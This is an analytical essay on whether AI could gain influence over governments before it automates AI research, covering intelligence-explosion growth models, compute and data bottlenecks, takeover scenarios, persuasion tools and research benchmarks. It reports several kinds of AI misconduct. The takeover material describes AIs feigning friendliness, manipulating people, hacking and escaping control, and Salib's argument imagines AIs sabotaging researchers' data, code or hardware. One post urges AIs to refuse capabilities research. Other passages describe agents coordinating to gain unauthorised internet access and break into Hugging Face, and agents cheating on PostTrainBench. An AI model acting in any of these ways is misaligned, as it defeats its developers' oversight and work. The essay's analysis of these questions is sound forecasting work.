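The percentage growth rate here is log *A*, which rises with *A*, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite at every date. *A* always takes the same time to square, so if it starts at 2, it reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 at equal intervals. Ord thinks growth might take this form if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The standard equation cannot produce this pattern, because any exponent above 1 gives a singularity.

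Growth without a singularity could still be extremely fast. If each round doubled *A* and took a month, *A* would rise 4,096-fold in a year. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the work and shortened each round, settle at a very fast exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. For anyone preparing for this, how fast growth could get matters more than whether the curve has a singularity.

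### What the estimates are based on

Since no laboratory has fully automated its research, estimates of *r* come from the history of human research. If the total effort put into a field doubles while its software becomes four times as efficient, efficiency has doubled twice, and *r* is 2. Forethought collected estimates of this kind from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition (computing power needed for training) | 1.4 |
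| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant to current AI, and its 5th-to-95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. More recently, Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The central values all imply acceleration, but two of the three intervals also include values at which progress would fade.

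Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how progress would speed up after full automation. On average across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of training efficiency would take about 76% as long as the last. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

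This calculation is cautious in leaving out any initial jump from suddenly having millions of researchers, but generous in using a λ of 1.40. That value means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, as if they never duplicated each other's work. Ord's version of the equation doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the difference between λ and β would be smaller, and the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. This is still very fast, so the result depends much less on λ than on whether *r* is above 1.

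Even with *r* below 1, progress could be rapid for a while. In an example from Forethought, *r* is 0.7 and software doubles in a month when full automation arrives. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If *r* were 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days. A government with a year to respond might therefore see little difference between slowing progress of this kind and an explosion.

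There are good reasons to doubt the historical estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields and ignores differences in researchers' ability. They argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Most estimates also use training efficiency, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently a model runs. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

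The largest problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some progress that looks like the work of researchers may have depended on having more chips each year, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed stock. But the estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run and entirely new capabilities, both of which would raise *r*. Forethought thinks each could perhaps double it. That gave a best guess of about 1 to 4, which Forethought cut to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed chips. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a similar set-up for a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The simulation held computing power for experiments constant, while AI labour rose in proportion to the level of software. Davidson and colleagues report its estimate as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance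 that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%, ignoring any human decision to slow it down.

Ord points out that a singularity depends on the entire future relationship between *A* and its rate of growth, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule one out. Measured returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion, but returns can fall later.

### Computing power for experiments

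Extra researchers may not make up for a shortage of chips to run experiments on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a company can replace computing power with labour. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, and acceleration depends on whether λ exceeds β, as before. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits total research effort no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made the next one easier (negative β). Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then also have set off an explosion.

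To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and they measured how much more of it the companies used per employee in response. The response was large, giving a σ of 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing power are good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so a near-full-size experiment needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

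The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu estimated research computing power from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but there is little reason to think the error was constant.

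A ceiling on research effort could also be high enough not to matter much. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case where σ is about 0.83, which makes labour and computing power only mild complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, compressing a year's progress into 12 days. A commenter objected that even this ceiling looks too low, because the ratio of labour to computing power has varied enormously without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson, who wrote the paper, found this persuasive for raw computing power, but less so if the scarce input is near-full-scale experiments.

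Forethought offers several ways around the bottleneck. One is that more efficient algorithms let researchers run experiments with less computing power. If they could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run an experiment of that size. However, better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful. If experiments have to keep up with those models, a company can run no more experiments than before. So this argument works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments that fall further behind the best models.

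Researchers may be able to learn about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's framework, learning from experiments a thousandth of full size lets a company run a thousand times as many, but this is a one-off gain. Removing the ceiling on progress would require AI to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large models. Forethought also suggests that researchers could turn to work that needs few chips, such as improving the software around a model, though this may reach a ceiling while the model stays the same. They could even turn to a new kind of AI designed largely by reasoning, but this is speculative.

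A related worry is that better algorithms may help only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in the main training phase has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, new algorithms would be useless until there were enough chips to run them, and progress at an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would stall. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they were buying them. If they could not get more chips, they might look for different algorithms, as university researchers already do to some extent.

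In practice the number of chips would keep rising. Davidson and colleagues also consider AI that designs better chips and, with robots, builds them. They estimate *r* at roughly 4 for chip technology and put the chance of acceleration at about 65% for chip design alone, 80% for chip production alone, and 90% for all three loops together. The chip loops would take effect more slowly because new chips and factories take years to develop and build. A shortage of computing power might therefore delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it, which would give governments more time.

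### Data and training time

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Companies may be able to make some of these gains, such as those from filtering out poor text, only once. Work on practice problems for the later stages of training could continue longer, and AI could help write them. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite research suggesting that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less.

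The shortage would vary by field, because automatic checking works much better for mathematics and programming than for negotiation or politics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow capabilities. An AI could keep getting faster at finding better algorithms while its broad capabilities improved slowly, if those depended on data available only from the outside world. So an acceleration in AI research would not guarantee an AI that could persuade voters or run a government department. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though it might lead to methods, such as learning from far fewer examples, that would accelerate the broad capabilities too.

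Long training runs are the clearest example of Ord's generation time. Forethought replies that the runs could get shorter. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 10 to train a more powerful model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish sooner. When progress is fast, a model that takes months to train is out of date by the time it is ready, so the company would have a strong reason to shorten its training runs. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

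This is convincing for the first few rounds. Cutting a three-month run to one month and then to ten days seems feasible, but repeating this indefinitely does not, and Ord expects every kind of loop to have some minimum length. One loop, rewriting the software around a model, can take seconds, while a better main training run takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly on their own.

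### What the models assume about human level

Most of these models start at full automation. Whitfill and Wu suppose that at some date somebody invents an AI that "perfectly substitutes for human AI researchers". Chan and colleagues make the same assumption in their calculation, as does Forethought, and Ord's simple version has no human researchers. These models therefore test whether human-level AI research is sufficient for an intelligence explosion. They don't show that it is necessary, and they provide little evidence about when it will arrive.

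The standard equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this assumption by using two measures of progress instead of one. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

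In this model, the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress can still accelerate indefinitely with a fixed number of people and chips if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, which requires the returns figure for each to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, while if only capability improves, AI can do more tasks but has to spread the same chips across all of them.

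How much the tasks left to people slow down research depends on how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. Under Amdahl's law, leaving 10% of the work to people limits the speed-up to 10 times, and Tadepalli's formula gives the same limit if tasks can't make up for each other at all. If they can do so moderately well, as Tadepalli assumes, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%, the limit rises to roughly 370 times. Nobody has measured how well tasks make up for each other in a real laboratory.

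Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), using task horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. These horizons have doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), much closer to the threshold. In simulations that varied all the inputs within their uncertainty, 49% produced a self-sustaining acceleration, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. The 49% is not an overall probability of an intelligence explosion, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training and assumes that success on METR's tasks is a good guide to the share of real research AI can do.

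Cunningham and colleagues, also without assuming full automation, ask how much a slightly better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Taking *r* as 1, they calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

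The actual figure appears to be lower, at about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing, so the average over the whole period may understate the effect of the newest models.

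The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues get an *r* of 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They also cite an estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that efficiency grows tenfold a year when the later stages of training are included. If only that figure changed, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% that Anthropic's staff reports imply. Tadepalli likewise finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

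## Theory: why influence over governments might come first, and the replies

Growth models estimate how quickly AI could get better at AI research, but they leave out its other abilities, including those that matter in politics. Bostrom deals with these in the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*, which lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the uses of each:

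| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people's decisions, escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport |
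| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A chatbot more persuasive than any human campaigner would not qualify if the world's parties, newspapers and lobbyists could together outdo it. An AI could therefore have a good deal of influence over a government without any of the six superpowers.

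Intelligence amplification stands out on the list because it can produce the others. An AI that is very good at AI research could build the social skills it lacks. In Bostrom's example of a takeover, an AI passes the crossover and goes through an intelligence explosion before it makes its long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes. This order is less likely if social skills are among the broad capabilities that depend on data from the outside world.

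One member of the reading group gave a practical reason for an AI to put research first. The AI might lose what it had learned each time it redesigned itself, so it would make sense to learn only the skills needed for self-improvement until the design settled. This argument is weaker for modern language models, because each new model learns about both rhetoric and programming from the same body of text.

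Another member pointed out that influence could come first and lead to self-improvement. An AI with the social-manipulation superpower could get human AI researchers to help it. Ordinary social skills might be enough if it also had a lot of money, which it could earn or steal. People would then be doing the research, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for recursive improvement by humans and AI agents working together.

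Recruiting people would not by itself cause an intelligence explosion, however, because the number of human researchers doesn't grow as AI improves. An AI might do more by using its influence to secure chips, electricity and building permits. AI companies already spend enormous sums on improving AI, so nobody has to manipulate them into it.

The guide quotes a review of the book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity, but Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared did not bring dominance. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, rather than what a person is to a mouse. If he is right, an AI could go through an intelligence explosion and still have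 little influence over governments.

### Power without an intelligence explosion

Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) starts from the usual argument that an AI could become superintelligent, which would let it take over the world. Superintelligence matters in this argument only because it includes the skills a takeover requires, and an AI might have those skills and no others. Sotala concentrates on three crucial capabilities: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The chapter he was summarising argues that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

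How capable the AI would have to be depends on its position and the defences against it. Sotala notes that someone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence. A mediocre AI with the same authority would be just as dangerous.

Sotala also considers advantages that fall short of world domination. A "major strategic advantage" is one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", meaning a risk of ten million deaths or more. Competition might lead an AI to act with only this lesser advantage. Suppose two rival AIs could each take over the world given enough time to prepare. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act while its own chances are still poor.

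But a major strategic advantage measures how much damage an AI could do, and the ability to kill people doesn't amount to the ability to govern them. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases would give an AI influence over a government mainly through threats. Sotala's peaceful scenarios are more relevant. In one, an AI officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. A minister's advisers could end up in the same position. In another, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another until they depend on AI, which later writers call gradual disempowerment. Even in that scenario, upgrades give some of the systems general intelligence before AI is making all the decisions, so only the early stages clearly come before human-level AI research.

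The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a more direct case for influence coming first in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, written when GPT-3 was new. He argues that persuasion does not require general human-level intelligence. Weak persuasion tools already existed, such as programs that test political messages and algorithms that choose what people read. He expected companies to build chatbots that somebody could retrain to promote an ideology. He also expected "coaches" that would follow a conversation and tell a human persuader what to say next, which a model might do well even if it was too weak to be good company itself. A member of the Bostrom reading group was less sure about extreme manipulation abilities, and thought they might require so much understanding that any system that had them would be generally intelligent anyway.

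Much of Kokotajlo's case is that an AI could gather far more data on persuasion than a person can. Some methods of persuasion work only when tailored exactly to a particular kind of listener, and a human persuader never gets enough attempts to find the right version. If one appeal wins over 10% of listeners and a revised one wins over 11%, detecting the difference reliably takes about 15,000 conversations with each version. A canvasser who manages 30 conversations a day would need about four years of working days to run that test, while a chatbot with a million suitable conversations a day could run about 30 such tests in a day.

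Kokotajlo calls the essay speculation. He thinks persuasion tools will probably improve slowly while defences improve too, and that society will become somewhat worse at working out what is true. He gives only a 5% chance that this problem is more important than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In his account, ideologies and governments use the tools, and the groups with the most money and data gain the most, so much of this influence would be human influence strengthened by AI.

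People could also lose control before any AI visibly takes power. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer do much about it. In one of his examples, AI is good only at persuasion, but politics has become so tribal that governments will not take the risk seriously. In another, weak and narrow AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. In a third, developers have contained a superhuman AI but do not know how to align it, and competitors are about to build their own. The point of no return could therefore come before or after human-level AI research.

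In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Likely routes include the spread of AI hardware, continued progress in algorithms, and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Barnett warns that it may be impossible to know when the point of no return will come. But governments could lose control in any of these ways without an AI influencing any official, so such a loss is not evidence that AI is good at politics.

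In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggests that a human-level AI might take over the world if it could spread copies of itself over the internet and seize control of infrastructure. "No 'foom' is required", he writes, referring to a rapid burst of self-improvement. He is persuaded by J. Storrs Hall's point that an AI trying to improve itself into a superpower would have to outpace the entire world economy. It would do better to specialise, sell its services and acquire power as people do. Tomasik observes that power-hungry people usually go to Wall Street, Silicon Valley or K Street, the home of Washington's lobbyists. An AI could spread by becoming a product that many people want to install.

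Copies of an AI can already cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident falls far short of running a country's infrastructure, but it happened while AI still failed at some research tasks that experienced people can do.

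Tomasik's scenario shows at most that AI could take over without an intelligence explosion. It does not show that AI would gain influence before it could do human-level AI research, because an AI that matched the best people at everything could also do AI research. Influence would come first only if "human level" meant the level of an average person, who can argue about politics but cannot design a neural network.

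### Why an AI might avoid building a better one

Even an AI that could improve itself might have reasons not to. In a question on the forum LessWrong, *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, KvmanThinking (2025) argues that an AI that alters its own weights risks altering its goals. To keep those goals while becoming more capable, it would need to understand its own workings very well. An AI clever enough for that might be able to take over the world without improving itself first.

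*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, develops the argument in detail. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, whether or not it has feelings. The standard case for fearing advanced AI is that a capable system could have almost any goal, that most goals give it reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown, and that alignment is hard. Salib points out that all three claims apply just as well to an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI.

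An AI built to make paper clips could copy its own reward rule into a successor. But if the rule rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the successor becomes a stronger competitor for the same steel. Even if the two systems shared one rule and one score, their goals might differ, because an AI can learn to value something that merely accompanied the reward during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, which were always scarce. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Similarly, the first paper-clip AI might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learned to value casting it. The first AI cannot simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that it doesn't know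 how to interpret.

An AI could not avoid the problem by modifying itself instead of building a separate system. *Embedded Agency* (2019) finds no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. In theory, an ideal agent that foresaw the effects of each change and judged them by its present goals would keep those goals. But *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that an agent that optimises imperfectly can lose its alignment exponentially as it modifies itself. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it is still an open question how well language-model systems would preserve their goals over many rounds of revision.

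Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. An AI that could align successors before it recognised any danger would never need to pause. Salib thinks the most likely of the six possible orders is recognising the danger, then self-improvement, then alignment. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can do leading AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

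Such AI systems might also want to stop people from building better ones. Salib suggests they could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware. Lobbying for strict AI laws would serve the same purpose. An AI could then have equally strong motives to influence governments and to prevent an intelligence explosion.

The main difficulty is that AI systems have not so far controlled whether they are used for AI research. When Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, AI could do little of this research. Models now do a good deal of it, even though models as old as GPT-4 could explain the danger he describes. One reply to KvmanThinking was that developers will have their models do this work as soon as the models can, whatever the models might prefer. Another commenter imagined 100 AI agents, of which 99 refuse to build a successor because it would not serve their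 goals. The hundredth builds it anyway, because it either doesn't care about that or has misjudged the risk.

The same commenter observed that today's agents don't seem to consider the matter. If a user asks one to speed up code that runs on AI chips, it will reorder operations and write tests, but it is very unlikely to investigate whether the code will help train a competitor and, if so, sabotage the code. Other commenters questioned whether systems like these have the stable goals that the argument assumes.

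Salib allows for some of this in a footnote. He excludes narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals but that people could use to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger. His argument therefore leaves out the form of recursive self-improvement that AI companies are already pursuing.

*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* urges AI systems to decline this work because each model would be building its own replacement, but concedes that companies could retrain or punish a model that refused. Readers of the post described role-playing exercises about the arrival of advanced AI. In one, the AI systems refused to start an intelligence explosion because they did not expect to be able to control the result. In another, an American AI refused to continue capabilities research until the AI companies put people it trusted in power. Human players presumably made these choices,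 so the games are weak evidence about real systems. Still, the second game suggests how research ability could become political influence, since a company or country that relied on AI for its research would have a lot to lose if the AI refused to work.

Some improvements would also put an AI's goals at less risk. Salib accepts that running on faster hardware would be relatively safe, though getting that hardware might involve conspicuous steps such as building a chip factory. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems could begin with an only slightly more capable successor that they can still trust. A small step is easier to check, but small errors could add up over many steps.

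Salib's argument therefore applies best to an AI that has stable goals, understands the risk and can resist its developers. Such an AI might well seek influence over governments rather than improve itself, but it would already be very powerful. Until one exists, companies' goals matter more than their models' preferences.

### How the two tasks compare

Comparing how hard it is to reach a high level of influence and a high level of AI research is more informative than comparing a small amount of influence with human-level research. The second comparison makes influence look easier, because an AI that changes a few votes already has some influence. By that standard influence is almost certain to come first, but AI has also been making useful contributions to research for some time.

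Chan and colleagues give several reasons why companies may automate AI research before most other work. The work is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a major advantage over its competitors. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else and have the best data on how they do it. Each experiment and code change can leave a record that a model could learn from.

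Politics also produces a huge amount of text, and chatbots collect conversations with ordinary people on nearly every subject, so an AI has plenty of material for learning to persuade the public. There is much less material on how ministers weigh advice in private or why one department carries out a policy well and another badly. People who know these things often learned them on the job and never wrote them down.

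The quality of feedback also depends on the kind of influence. A chatbot can find out whether someone says they have changed their mind almost as quickly as a computer can test a change to training code. For this reason, Kokotajlo expects modern persuasion tools to learn faster than earlier propagandists did. But a change of opinion after a conversation may not last until election day, and an election gives only one result every few years, which can have many causes. There are also only 100 United States senators, so it is impossible to run 15,000 trials on them for each version of an appeal. Research can involve long waits too, but even a three-month training run is short compared with a term of office.

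Mistakes in research usually waste time and computing power, and the laboratory can try again. Failures in mass persuasion are similarly easy to recover from, since a chatbot that fails to convince one voter can try the next. Mistakes in administration are much harder to recover from. An AI that wrongly cancels people's benefits does immediate harm, and officials who catch an AI manipulating them may shut it down.

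People also resist attempts to influence them. Voters grow wary of methods they have seen before, and rival parties can adopt the same tools. AI research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, but it doesn't face this kind of resistance, and one laboratory can often use another's published results. Kokotajlo accepts that if every ideology had equally powerful persuasion tools, the balance between them might not change. An AI could therefore become much more persuasive without gaining much influence. It would need at least a temporary lead over its opponents.

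Opponents can also change the rules. One member of the *Superintelligence 8* reading group worried about an AI that acquired much of the world's wealth by trading stocks. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets before tolerating that. Governments might act more slowly, but they can ban a campaign tool or cancel a contract, and an AI that relies on human institutions for its influence is vulnerable to such decisions.

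An AI that does research needs permission from one company, which is usually eager to give it, while formal power over a government involves elections, laws, courts and many officials. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". Earning trust also takes time, and another member of the reading group noted that an AI could not get sensitive military and government information until it was trusted.

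Informal authority could grow much faster. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule an opaque AI system that had labelled someone "high-risk". He argues that if experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to resist a superhuman one. He offers this as an analogy and does not measure how often judges defer. He sees the same risk in AI research, where people might keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe. Human consent may therefore become a weak check in both government and AI research, though a government has more people who could withhold it.

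Finally, companies are openly trying to automate AI research, while legal and reputational risks discourage them from building tools for political manipulation. Kokotajlo thinks this restraint could end suddenly. As persuasion tools become cheaper and less risky to build, someone may try building them, and richer groups would then feel pressure to build better ones.

These differences make it plausible that AI will become very good at mass persuasion before it reaches human-level AI research. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar prediction in 2023. Running a government department well looks harder than automating research, because the feedback is worse and mistakes do more harm. Holding power against active opposition looks harder still. AI could gain influence as an adviser sooner if officials accept a low standard of advice.

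### Whether influence would replace research as the threshold

Even if AI gained serious influence over a government first, human-level AI research could still be an important threshold. If a chatbot helped elect a government that repealed AI safety laws, this might change who controls later systems and how carefully people build them, but it would not make the chatbot any better at designing its successor. The influence could affect the outcome more than reaching that threshold would.

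The answer depends on what the threshold is used for. The automation of research is still important for forecasting how capable AI will be in five years. But the time governments have to regulate AI may run out before research is automated, because a government that depends on AI, or that faces voters whom AI has persuaded, may no longer be willing to act.

Influence over governments could also change when AI reaches the research threshold. Faster approval of power stations and chip factories would bring the date forward, while requiring licences for large training runs might delay it. An AI could also take both routes to power. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, notes that an AI could gain a lot of power gradually and later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

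How much early influence matters also depends on whether people can undo it. Voters can change their minds and ministers can dismiss an adviser, at least while humans hold formal power. A discovery that makes AI more capable is harder to undo, because other people can copy it. Temporary influence would matter most if it stopped governments from restraining AI while they still could, since by the time voters or officials changed their minds, it might be too late to restrain it.

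An intelligence explosion would not guarantee political influence either. Conitzer describes several possible outcomes. The mildest is a "supercharged" version of today's AI, which is much better at hacking and proving theorems but acts on the physical world only through existing connections. Institutions that move at human speed might then keep much of their power for a while. In his more extreme cases, AI runs factories and robots directly, or thinks in ways that people cannot follow. Elections might then still take place on schedule but have little effect. Conitzer is not sure that anyone has thought much about which outcome is most likely.

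## Tests of AI systems on machine-learning research

Researchers have tried to measure how close AI is to human-level research with controlled tests. Every test sets part of the job in advance. Usually a person chooses the problem and writes a program to score the answers, so the AI only has to find a better answer. A few tests also leave the AI to decide which experiments to run, what the results mean and when to stop. AI systems now beat human experts on a good number of problems that are scored automatically, but they have mostly failed when the task was to discover something new.

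### Improving code by search

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to improve programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs and scores each version. AlphaEvolve gives the language model an earlier version from its database, along with a few others that scored well. The model proposes changes to the earlier version, and the evaluator runs and scores the result. If the new version scores well, it enters the database and can become the starting point for further changes. The database keeps a varied set of good programs as well as the best one, because a search that only changes the best program tends to get stuck.

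AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement on a method from 1969. And it made one component of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. Since Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, the faster training code is a small example of recursive self-improvement. But a 1% saving makes the next round only about 1.01 times as fast, far too little to set off an acceleration.

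The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar search to an AI agent's own code. It starts with one coding agent, a language model in a simple harness. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads records of coding tasks it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own harness. The new version attempts problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker versions stay too, since a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a better one later.

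Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The agents built themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and began producing several solutions and choosing among them. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes instead of its improved successors, and the score still reached about 39%. Most of the gain therefore came from the search, and a smaller part from agents getting better at improving agents. The language model's weights never changed, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that some parts of the search process also stayed fixed.

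### Research problems with an automatic score

Early benchmarks compared agents with people on a wider range of research engineering. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. In October 2024 the best agent would have earned at least a bronze medal in 17% of them. METR's RE-Bench has seven problems, which 61 experts also attempted. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), agents must reproduce 20 recent papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21%, while researchers who had doctorates or were studying for them scored 41% on a subset of the papers after 48 hours.

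Those agents are several generations old, so their scores are now less useful than the pattern in RE-Bench, where agents made quick progress and then stalled while people kept learning from their experiments. This weakness seems to be fading. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models 40 hours of chip time on research problems. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. They also cite evidence that agents now approach expert researchers' cost-effectiveness on optimisation tasks similar to those at leading laboratories.

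PostTrainBench covers a larger part of the job. An agent has ten hours and one H100 chip to refine a small language model that has finished its main training, and it can use any method. In his newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports that the best score rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months. The official refined versions of the same models score 51.1%, according to *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself*, a digest of conference papers, though their developers had far more time and computing power. The digest adds that the best agent also cheated the most, with 12 warnings of contamination from test material over 84 runs.

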